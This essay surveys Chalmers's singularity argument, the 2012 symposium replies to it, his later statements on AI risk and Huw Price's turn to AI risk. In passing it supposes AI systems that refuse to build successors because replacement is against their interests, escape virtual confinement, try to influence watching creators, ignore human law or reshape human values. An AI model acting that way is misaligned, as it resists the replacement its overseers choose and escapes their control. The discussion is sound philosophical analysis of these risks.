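In July 2009, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) announced that Chalmers would speak in New York that October. Discover's *Singularity Summit 2009* gave the title of his talk as "Simulation and the Singularity". Wood, who was in the audience, called him the star speaker of the day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009). According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Chalmers rejected copying the human brain as the path to superintelligent AI and proposed evolving programs inside a simulation instead. Brain emulation has a larger role in the paper, and the second step of the argument shows why.

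Over the following months Chalmers discussed the subject in New York, Delhi, Tucson, Sydney and elsewhere. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics hosted his lecture at Oxford in May 2010.

He also visited the US Military Academy at West Point, where cadets and staff considered whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger. Chalmers wrote in a footnote that they agreed it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He added that one might expect an AI arms race once people understood what was at stake.

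Not every philosopher who heard him was impressed. Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece posted online by the emerging-technologies think tank IEET, that Chalmers "reads too much science fiction". Pigliucci thought the argument started from the extraordinary growth in computing power. The published version doesn't start there, and in it Chalmers wrote that hardware trends were not a good guide to when AI would arrive.

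Chalmers later said that he wrote the paper to make the discussion clearer and more rigorous, and to bring it to academic philosophers and scientists, who might have much to contribute. He acknowledged that others had discussed the main ideas many times before. He thought that numbered premises would help because anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false, and could then see what denying it would imply.

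### The steps from human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means superintelligence. With his time limits written in, the argument is:

1. There will be AI within centuries, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, unless a defeater prevents it.
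3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take an extra century, unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would have made the conclusion nearly trivial. He thought it reasonable to expect AI+ and AI++ within years of the previous step, but he allowed decades because that made the premises harder to deny.

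**Human-level AI.** Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that a brain could be emulated, meaning that its internal processes could be simulated closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he saw no limit that would stop them before they reached the brain. An emulation that behaved much as a human does would count as AI.

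Several well-known critics of AI deny that a computer could do this. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers thought Penrose was wrong, but added that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If brains use special quantum processes, engineers could try to build machines that use them too.

The philosopher John Searle made a different objection, that even a successful emulation of a brain might not have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Even if Searle were right that a machine understands nothing, it could still design a better machine, cure a disease or win a war, and the effect on everyone else would be the same. This definition left open whether a superintelligent machine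 would have experiences, which matters for deciding whether it would be bad to switch the machine off.

Someone could still deny the first premise by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could copy. Chalmers is better placed than most to assess this view because he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the idea that consciousness is more than physical. He saw little evidence for the strong form the objection requires, but conceded that the matter was not entirely settled.

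Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. This assumes that evolution didn't need enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. After reading his commentators, Chalmers decided to rely mainly on the argument from emulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

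**Greater-than-human AI.** The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible since, as he put it, better sex does not lead to babies who are geniuses. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, at least beyond a certain point, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. He could therefore use emulation to show that human-level AI is possible and still reject it as the path to superintelligence.

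Chalmers expected other methods to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers who had produced human-level AI through machine learning could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation came first, emulated brains on fast hardware could help find one of these other methods. An opponent would have to say that human intelligence happens to be at a peak from which no easy path leads higher, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither claim very plausible, but he did not disprove either.

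The third premise, about superintelligence, is a more exact form of Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in their intelligence. If every machine in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series will eventually reach superintelligence.

Chalmers suggested treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that multiple takes 49 generations, the smallest *n* for which 1.1ⁿ ≥ 100. At one generation a year, this would take about half a century. Chalmers expected these steps to go faster than the one from humans to AI+, because the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

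The argument works only if the gains do not shrink along the way. The necessary assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and wrote in 2012 that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on issues of this kind.

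Chalmers's positive case for the proportionality thesis was fairly short. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and thought the difference in their ability to design things was relatively small, even though Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This example shows that a modest advantage in talent can matter enormously. It is weaker evidence for the thesis, which is about designers whose products are more intelligent than they are, because the machines Turing designed were nowhere near as intelligent as he was.

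In 2012, Chalmers reported a good test of the reasoning from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. The example was a superteacher, whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not be able to make pupils 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machine designers don't have to work with the same brain every time. But the comparison shows that the form of the argument is not enough to establish its conclusion, and that the proportionality thesis needs evidence about machines in particular.

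Chalmers noted that his conclusion still follows if the thesis holds for only one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also noted that whether the thesis is true depends on how intelligence is measured, because equal improvements look like shrinking ones on a logarithmic scale. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements about who or what is more intelligent.

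### The same argument without a measure of intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, especially in machines that are very different from people. Chalmers thought he could replace intelligence in his argument with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity people care about that increases when G increases enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both capacities will explode unless a defeater prevents it.

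For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. It is plausible that better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, and that this would help with at least some kinds of reasoning. The link is less obvious for other things that people want, such as wisdom, peace or happiness. Chalmers pointed out that a very good designer could create happy systems without being happy itself, if it chose to.

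This version of the argument is useful because it distinguishes between abilities that are grouped together under the word "intelligence." Someone can believe that machines will become extraordinarily good at writing programs and still doubt that they will become equally good at running or conquering a country. Chalmers called the degree of correlation between such abilities a substantive open question, though he suspected it would be high enough to make any intelligence explosion interesting.

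### What could stop it

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups: the necessary self-amplifying capacity might be missing, it might not bring other abilities with it, or nobody might use it.

| Obstacle | What would go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No capacity keeps amplifying itself | Each generation gains less than the one before |
| Correlation | The capacity grows but others do not | Machines program brilliantly but can't solve social problems |
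| Manifestation | Intelligent systems do not use the capacity | A war destroys the technology, or governments ban the research |

Chalmers took diminishing returns most seriously among the structural obstacles, but he argued that even with them, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. He was also not very worried that designers would get stuck at a point where every small change made things worse, because they could jump to a quite different design.

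Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most serious group. Some are circumstantial, such as a disaster or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, and he thought these the most likely. People might lose the desire to build such machines as the time approached, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it, although it was not obvious to him that prevention could work indefinitely. The machines might also decline to create their successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they realized that being replaced was not in their interests.

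A believer in the singularity could answer that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create successors would be enough. Chalmers agreed, as long as that machine was the first AI+. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

His conclusion is therefore conditional. A reader could accept all three premises and still think superintelligence will probably never exist, because a war or a ban is likely to come first. Chalmers found it far from obvious that there would be defeaters, and wrote that the singularity was "certainly not out of the question". He thought this was reason enough to take the hypothesis very seriously. If motivation is the main obstacle, people's decisions can affect whether superintelligence arrives, so it makes sense to think about those decisions beforehand.

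### His forecasts, sixteen years later

In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", though he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

By 2026 he was saying that AI had moved much faster than he and many others expected. In ry's transcript, he told Hayes that AI systems were already at least as good as an average human at all kinds of things, including mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy. He also mentioned five-minute Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In one, judges took the chatbot to be the human 74% of the time. Chalmers cautioned that the conversations were short and the judges were ordinary people from the internet. Such tests are still a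 fair comparison with his forecast, because in 2010 he had defined intelligence by behaviour and human-level AI by comparison with an average person. If being that good at so many tasks counts as human-level AI in his sense, it arrived about halfway through the period in which it would have surprised him.

By his own account, his view that software was the bottleneck has not held up well either. He told Hayes that the neural networks that set off the current boom in 2012 were similar in basic architecture to much older ones, and that the big difference was computing power. This suggests that hardware limited researchers in 2010 more than he had thought. The error doesn't damage the paper's argument, because he had allowed centuries for the first step. But it does show that predicting a late arrival is not always the cautious choice, since someone who relied on his personal forecast would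 have had less time to prepare than they expected.

### His advice

Chalmers then asked how people could improve the chances of a good outcome, and warned that he would offer only the crudest generalisations. He credited the Singularity Institute with examining many of the same issues in much more depth.

Most of his advice concerned values, broadly defined as any goals or preferences a system has. He argued that what happens in a world with superintelligent machines may depend largely on what those machines value. Indifference to humans would be enough for a disaster, as in Bostrom's example of the giant calculator. If a system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

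He thought it would be safest, if possible, to begin with emulated or enhanced human brains. These would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, including the faults, but at least those faults are familiar. He doubted that anyone could persuade researchers to give up other kinds of AI in the meantime, so he also considered how to give human-friendly values to a machine not based on a human.

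The designers of a directly programmed machine might be able to write its goals in. They could influence the values of a machine that learned by rewarding certain kinds of action, but they would have less direct control over the result. Chalmers worried more about machines that had evolved, because systems that exist because they were good at reproducing are not especially likely to defer to another species. The values also need to be chosen carefully, since a machine with the goal of fulfilling human values might change them to ones that are easier to fulfil. Even a machine with good values might fail to pass them on, for example if an emergency forced it to create a powerful successor in a hurry.

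Yudkowsky and others wanted a mathematical proof that an AI and all its successors would remain benign. Chalmers considered this an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first human-level or superintelligent machines.

He also recommended going slowly. Designers could give the first systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them carefully, and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. Chalmers admitted that this was very far from foolproof. Competition for money, prestige or military advantage might lead developers to ignore any precaution that slowed them down, as the discussion at West Point had suggested. He mostly left aside how to make anyone follow his advice. This is a large omission, since he believed the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion were motivational.

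Finally, he advised developers to begin in virtual worlds, where they could observe a system before it could act on the physical one. He did not think confinement would hold a superintelligence that wanted to get out, but he thought it could give people some time to study earlier, weaker systems. Chalmers wrote that if those systems turned out badly but were conscious, switching off the whole simulation would be a form of genocide, and he suggested running it more slowly instead.

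How much this matters depends partly on a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, though he was not certain. If Hume was right, people cannot count on intelligence to make a machine benign.

### Why he gave no verdict on the outcome

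Chalmers declined to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He listed the end of disease and poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers. He found the question hard because nobody knew what would happen, and because people could disagree about the value of an outcome even if they could predict it. He thought that machines replacing humans altogether would plausibly be bad from a human point of view. But he saw a case that it would be good from a neutral point of view, at least for someone who believes that more intelligent and complex lives have more value.

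Chalmers wrote that if superintelligent machines existed, humans could die out, live apart from them, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He favoured the last of these, and wrote more about it in the paper than about the dangers. He thought the safest way to do it would be gradual uploading, in which a computer takes over the brain's functions one part at a time. He joked that he was writing about the subject so that some future being might reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong", in case uploading came too late for him.

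In 2010, Chalmers argued that the subject deserved study. He said disaster would follow if a powerful machine had the wrong values, but he did not estimate how likely that was.

### His statements on AI risk from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a standard source for "the argument for AGI ruin", meaning a catastrophe for humanity caused by artificial general intelligence. He preferred a source with explicit premises and a conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) answered that many separate lines of evidence, rather than any crisp deductive argument, had convinced the people who expected ruin.

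Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers with lists of considerations. Erhardt (2023) reports in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* that Chalmers said he saw many relevant points but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and eventually proposed a formulation himself. Erhardt thought the two men had partly talked past each other, and wrote another version, which relies on the familiar point that most possible goals compete with human ones for limited resources. Erhardt added that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, so a powerful AI will most likely have goals that conflict with human values.

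The argument depends heavily on the step about training. Erhardt supported this step by analogy with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped people to reproduce but left them with many other desires. The analogy is suggestive, but developers, unlike natural selection, can watch the results and correct them. Chalmers had pointed out in 2010 that they could exert at least some control by choosing what to reward. The analogy can't show whether this control is good enough for a machine more intelligent than its developers.

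Later that month Chalmers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which DW reported on 30 May in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories agreed that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a priority, as it should pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Signing went further than saying that the subject deserved study, but it did not commit anyone to believing that extinction was likely. Daniel Dennett, who had argued in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper that other subjects were more important, also signed.

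By June 2026 Chalmers was willing to say that he found it very hard to be optimistic about AI on balance, because the possible harms were so large. He told Hayes, in ry's transcript, that "the risks are enormous" and that machines more intelligent than people would be very difficult to control. He still found the subject tremendously exciting as a philosopher, and thought AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. The worst case he mentioned was human extinction. He also worried that people might survive but have very little left to do because machines did all the work, which he thought could easily lead to a widespread loss of meaning and purpose. He did not put a probability on either outcome.

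## The 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper: who replied and what they objected

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 articles in response to Chalmers's paper, in two issues. The plan began at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a talk on the singularity. He and Uziel Awret, who became the guest editor, decided to ask philosophers, AI researchers, futurists, science fiction writers and others for commentaries. Awret later wrote that some of the pieces were invited and others submitted.

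### Who replied

In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 28 authors by field. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The other eleven included an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, two writers and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. He also sorted the articles by attitude: about four were wholeheartedly in favour of the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. That makes 25, because he did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. Combining the two lists, with Bostrom and Shulman's joint article under philosophy, gives these numbers:

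| Field | In favour | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other fields | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All articles | 4 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The four enthusiasts were the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. None of the philosophers was wholeheartedly in favour.

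These numbers cover only how likely a singularity is, not how dangerous it would be. By Chalmers's count, about twelve articles dealt mainly with whether a singularity would happen, and only three with how to get through it safely. The rest were about consciousness, personal identity, science fiction, theology and what a singularity would be like.

The symposium is also weaker evidence of academic interest than its 26 articles might suggest. The editors had asked for many of them, and Awret did not say how many people declined. Several contributors were already interested in the subject. Hutter, Shulman and the AI researcher Drew McDermott had commented on the 2010 paper, and Chalmers thanked them in it, while Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing about such machines for years. A commentary on a famous colleague's paper is also fairly safe to publish, especially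 when he has promised to answer it. Still, Bostrom's 2003 article in *Futures* had attracted only five commentaries, and several people wrote articles replying to Chalmers even though they thought he was wrong.

### Which premises they challenged

Chalmers had planned to make critics say which premise they rejected, but by his account only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the premises in detail: McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

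Three of the other respondents thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body in an environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give a machine a body and put it among other intelligent systems. He also thought his argument would work just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence". His answer about bodies is convincing, but his answer about understanding would not persuade Greenfield, who, according to Awret, denied that the brain is computational and so rejected the emulation argument from the start.

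The fourth was the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, whom Chalmers may have treated unfairly. Chalmers answered Aleksander's claims that human-level AI was far off and that building anything better would require complete self-knowledge. But according to Awret's summary, Aleksander also argued that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which directly challenges the third premise.

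Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer can't create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human brains do nothing an ordinary computer couldn't do, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

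Plotnitsky doubted that people could emulate anything as complex as a brain. Chalmers allowed until the end of the century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence was already growing and would eventually reach the level Chalmers predicted. Average IQ scores, for instance, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers pointed out that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

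The objection that changed Chalmers's argument most came from two sympathisers, Shulman and Bostrom. They applied Bostrom's work on observation selection effects to the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve would live on such a planet, so their existence would not show that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument could be rescued in ways such as citing evidence that octopuses evolved intelligence separately. Chalmers largely agreed with them, but he gave the argument a secondary role because of this objection and the worry about complexity.

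### McDermott and the shrinking gains

McDermott, of Yale, made the most important objection to the third premise, that machines more intelligent than people would lead to superintelligence. In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012), he called the argument unsound because a series of increases "will reach a limit" if each is exponentially smaller than the one before.

An example like Chalmers's own, with gains that halve each time, shows the problem. If a machine scores 100 on an intelligence scale and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, they can improve forever without passing 120. But if every generation gains at least one point, they pass 120 by the 21st generation and 1,000 by the 901st, and they eventually pass any level.

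Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ, the minimum gain that the argument stipulates for every generation, which rules out the shrinking series. He was right logically, but stipulating this gain doesn't ensure that real machines would achieve it, so the worry now applies to the premise that each machine could build a successor that much better than itself. Chalmers accepted that one could question this premise, which depends on his proportionality thesis, and wrote that it was "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

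Even with a guaranteed minimum gain per generation, superintelligence could take far longer than the decades Chalmers's premise allows. If superintelligence means a score of 10,000, a hundred times the starting level, machines that gain 10 points per generation need 990 generations to reach it, compared with 49 for Chalmers's gains of 10%. At one generation a year, 990 generations take about ten centuries.

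Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling either. Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this depends on how quickly they shrink. If the gains are 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the machines pass 120 in the fourth generation and have no upper limit. But they would need 12,367 generations to pass 200 and more than 10³⁸ to pass 1,000, so in practice this series is hardly better than McDermott's.

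Ord also considers how long each generation takes. If each generation took a week and gained 10 points, superintelligence would arrive in 19 years. He proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. This doesn't damage Chalmers's argument, which requires only a very high level of intelligence, but Chalmers needed a premise about the speed of the gains as well as their size.

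McDermott also objected that no method of improving machines works without limit. Chalmers answered that he had relied on improvable methods only for the short step from human-level AI to something better, and that more intelligent machines would then think of new methods. He conceded that he had no conclusive argument that superintelligence was possible.

Chalmers also replied to the view that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. McDermott allowed that there could be hundreds of machines somewhat more intelligent than people. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. The example somewhat overstates what thinking alone can achieve, since the project also had to build enormous factories and run experiments, and faster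 thinking could not have sped up some of that work. Even so, a large speed advantage would matter a great deal in work that people do mostly by thinking.

### Thorstad's version of the objection

Thorstad (2024) develops McDermott's worry most fully in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

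Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In 1960, a well-known model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks that research usually slows down too, because people find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference by using far more money and labour.

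Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's main example, the difference between Turing and an average person. He argues that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that large gains would continue through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

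The figures for chips are less discouraging than they look. If the industry doubled the capacity of chips every two years, it achieved about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling allowed twice as many of them to run, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work, and the doublings would come faster and faster. Ord describes recent economic models along these lines, which can produce explosive growth even with diminishing returns.

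But chips also need factories, energy and raw materials, and here Thorstad has a better argument. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still be alarming, but it is much less than some descriptions of an intelligence explosion require.

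Thorstad's evidence about performance is harder to interpret. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten at any level, so the same progress could just as well be called exponential. Chalmers recognised in 2010 that his proportionality thesis has the same problem.

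More recent research has not settled the matter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that even if systems get better at improving AI over a few generations, this would not show that progress will keep accelerating. It lists whether such gains compound as a question for future research.

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced the evidence it needs, though he does not claim that an explosion is impossible. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. One can accept his argument and still want people to study the possibility. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position. After evaluating recent philosophical criticism, it concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly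 improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

### Prinz and the simulation argument

According to *The Singularity, Again*, the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ned Block had both commented on an earlier talk by Chalmers on the subject, and Block had suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" with no single ability that could explode. Prinz's symposium paper, "Singularity and Inevitable Doom", made a stranger argument.

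Prinz's reply relied on Bostrom's simulation argument. If one original civilisation becomes superintelligent and runs a thousand simulated worlds, each with as many people as the original, then only one person in 1,001 lives in the original world. Someone who can't tell which kind of world they live in should therefore bet on being simulated. Prinz inferred that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already and we are probably living in a simulation that superintelligent beings created. He thought that these beings would destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them, a catastrophe that would be a "defeater" in Chalmers's terms.

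Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but not with Prinz's use of it. He thought superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended, and look only at the statistics. A simulated superintelligence would be most dangerous to creators who were watching it, because it could try to influence them. If nobody was watching and the creators had taken precautions, they would have little reason to destroy the simulations.

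Neither man had any evidence about how such creators behave, so both were guessing. Chalmers's conclusion didn't depend on who was right, because it already allowed for catastrophes. Prinz also made the more ordinary suggestion that people might destroy themselves first through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered, "Perhaps so, perhaps not," and his conclusion allowed for that too.

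### Three proposals for a safe outcome

The three articles about safety each proposed a different means of control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop people from building others until they understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but expected the nanny to come too late. It would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent ordinary AI first. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate one.

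Hanson compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between older and younger generations, and proposed handling it through law and contracts. Chalmers replied that very powerful machines might want nothing people could offer and might have no reason to obey human law. He mentioned what had happened when human societies invaded indigenous peoples' lands. He said contracts might work with machines that valued keeping their agreements, but the main problem would then be giving them those values.

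Roman Yampolskiy, also an AI researcher, analysed how to confine an AI and thought that people should never release it, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers disagreed that it should never be released. He thought that somebody would probably release an AI sooner or later, and that it would be better for the first one released to be benign.

### Whether other subjects mattered more

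At least two contributors thought it was a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if others are more important. Even if the chance of a singularity this century was only 1%, he wanted a hundred people to work on it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

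Chalmers did no calculation, but the size of the stakes makes his figure look modest. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance of a singularity and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, the expected death toll among the seven billion people alive in 2012 is seven million. If the work of a hundred people reduced the danger by a thousandth, it would save an expected 7,000 lives. Someone who thinks the hundred people's work would achieve nothing can still reject this argument.

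The reply is less effective once the subject has hundreds of researchers and large donors, because it supports a minimum amount of attention but doesn't show how much more would be worthwhile. Thorstad raises the newer form of the objection in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025. He argues for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative scenarios. In his 2024 paper, he wrote that belief in the singularity had helped move charitable giving away from global health. Money given to one subject can't go to the other, so it is no longer enough to answer that the world is big enough for both.

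Dennett kept discussing the subject but did not accept Chalmers's view of it. In his contribution to the symposium, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), he praised the paper's "impressive scholarship" but wrote mostly about Chalmers's theory of consciousness. In a 2015 essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, he wrote that the idea had "the earmarks of an urban legend" and named Chalmers, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "illustrious converts" who made it harder to dismiss. Brockman (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, reported that more than 1,200 people came to hear Dennett and Chalmers discuss whether superintelligence is impossible in Brooklyn in March 2019.

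## Huw Price: from the philosophy of time to a case for caution

Chalmers had been thinking about an intelligence explosion for almost twenty years when he published his paper. Huw Price became interested in AI risk suddenly, through a conversation in a taxi in 2011, and was writing about it for the public about a year later.

Price is an Australian philosopher who taught for most of his career at the University of Sydney. According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Huw Price*, he ran Sydney's Centre for Time from 2002 to 2012, and he specialises in pragmatism, the philosophy of time and the foundations of quantum theory. His books include *Facts and the Function of Truth* (1988) and *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996), according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he later helped to found at Cambridge. In 2011 he became Bertrand Russell Professor of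 Philosophy at Cambridge.

Of these subjects, pragmatism mattered most to his writing about AI. A pragmatist in Price's sense approaches a puzzling idea, such as truth, by first asking what it does for the people who use it, rather than what it is.

### The conversation with Tallinn

In late August 2011 Price was in Copenhagen for a conference run by FQXi, an institute that funds research on foundational questions in physics. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), he shared a taxi to the conference dinner with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, and asked him what he did these days. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. In his *New York Times* essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident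 as from heart disease or cancer.

Price already knew of Good's intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing. He was especially struck to hear this concern from someone as practical and successful in software as Tallinn. Tallinn's career was a better reason to listen to him than to adopt his estimate, because it showed that he understood software but not that he could forecast the effects of machines nobody had built. Price listened but didn't adopt the estimate. Ten years later, CSER (2021) described the two men as chatting about global catastrophic risk in general, but Price said in both of his earlier accounts that the subject was AI.

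Tallinn also spoke at the conference, on 30 August. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was in the audience and wrote about the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She reported that Tallinn had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he worried it would wipe them out. She expected creating such an AI to take much longer. She thought the hard part was building something that would run as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also thought that a really intelligent species would see that life is precious, because it takes time and resources to create, and that only a stupid species would destroy it carelessly.

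Hossenfelder admitted she knew little about the topic and wasn't taking it very seriously. Some of her readers answered with the example of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. She replied that such a machine would discover the benefits of diversity, since varied forms of life cope better with disturbances. Perhaps it would, but it could get that diversity from many kinds of machine, without any people. She also asked why human extinction should bother her if something more intelligent took over and nobody suffered, a question Chalmers had also found hard.

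Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, who was already worried about dangerous technologies, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

### The suspicious package

Price and Tallinn first made their case to the public in *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. CSER's copy is dated 5 August 2012. They compared AI to a suspicious package. Security services send expensive robots to examine unattended packages, even though they know very few contain bombs, because a mistake could do so much harm.

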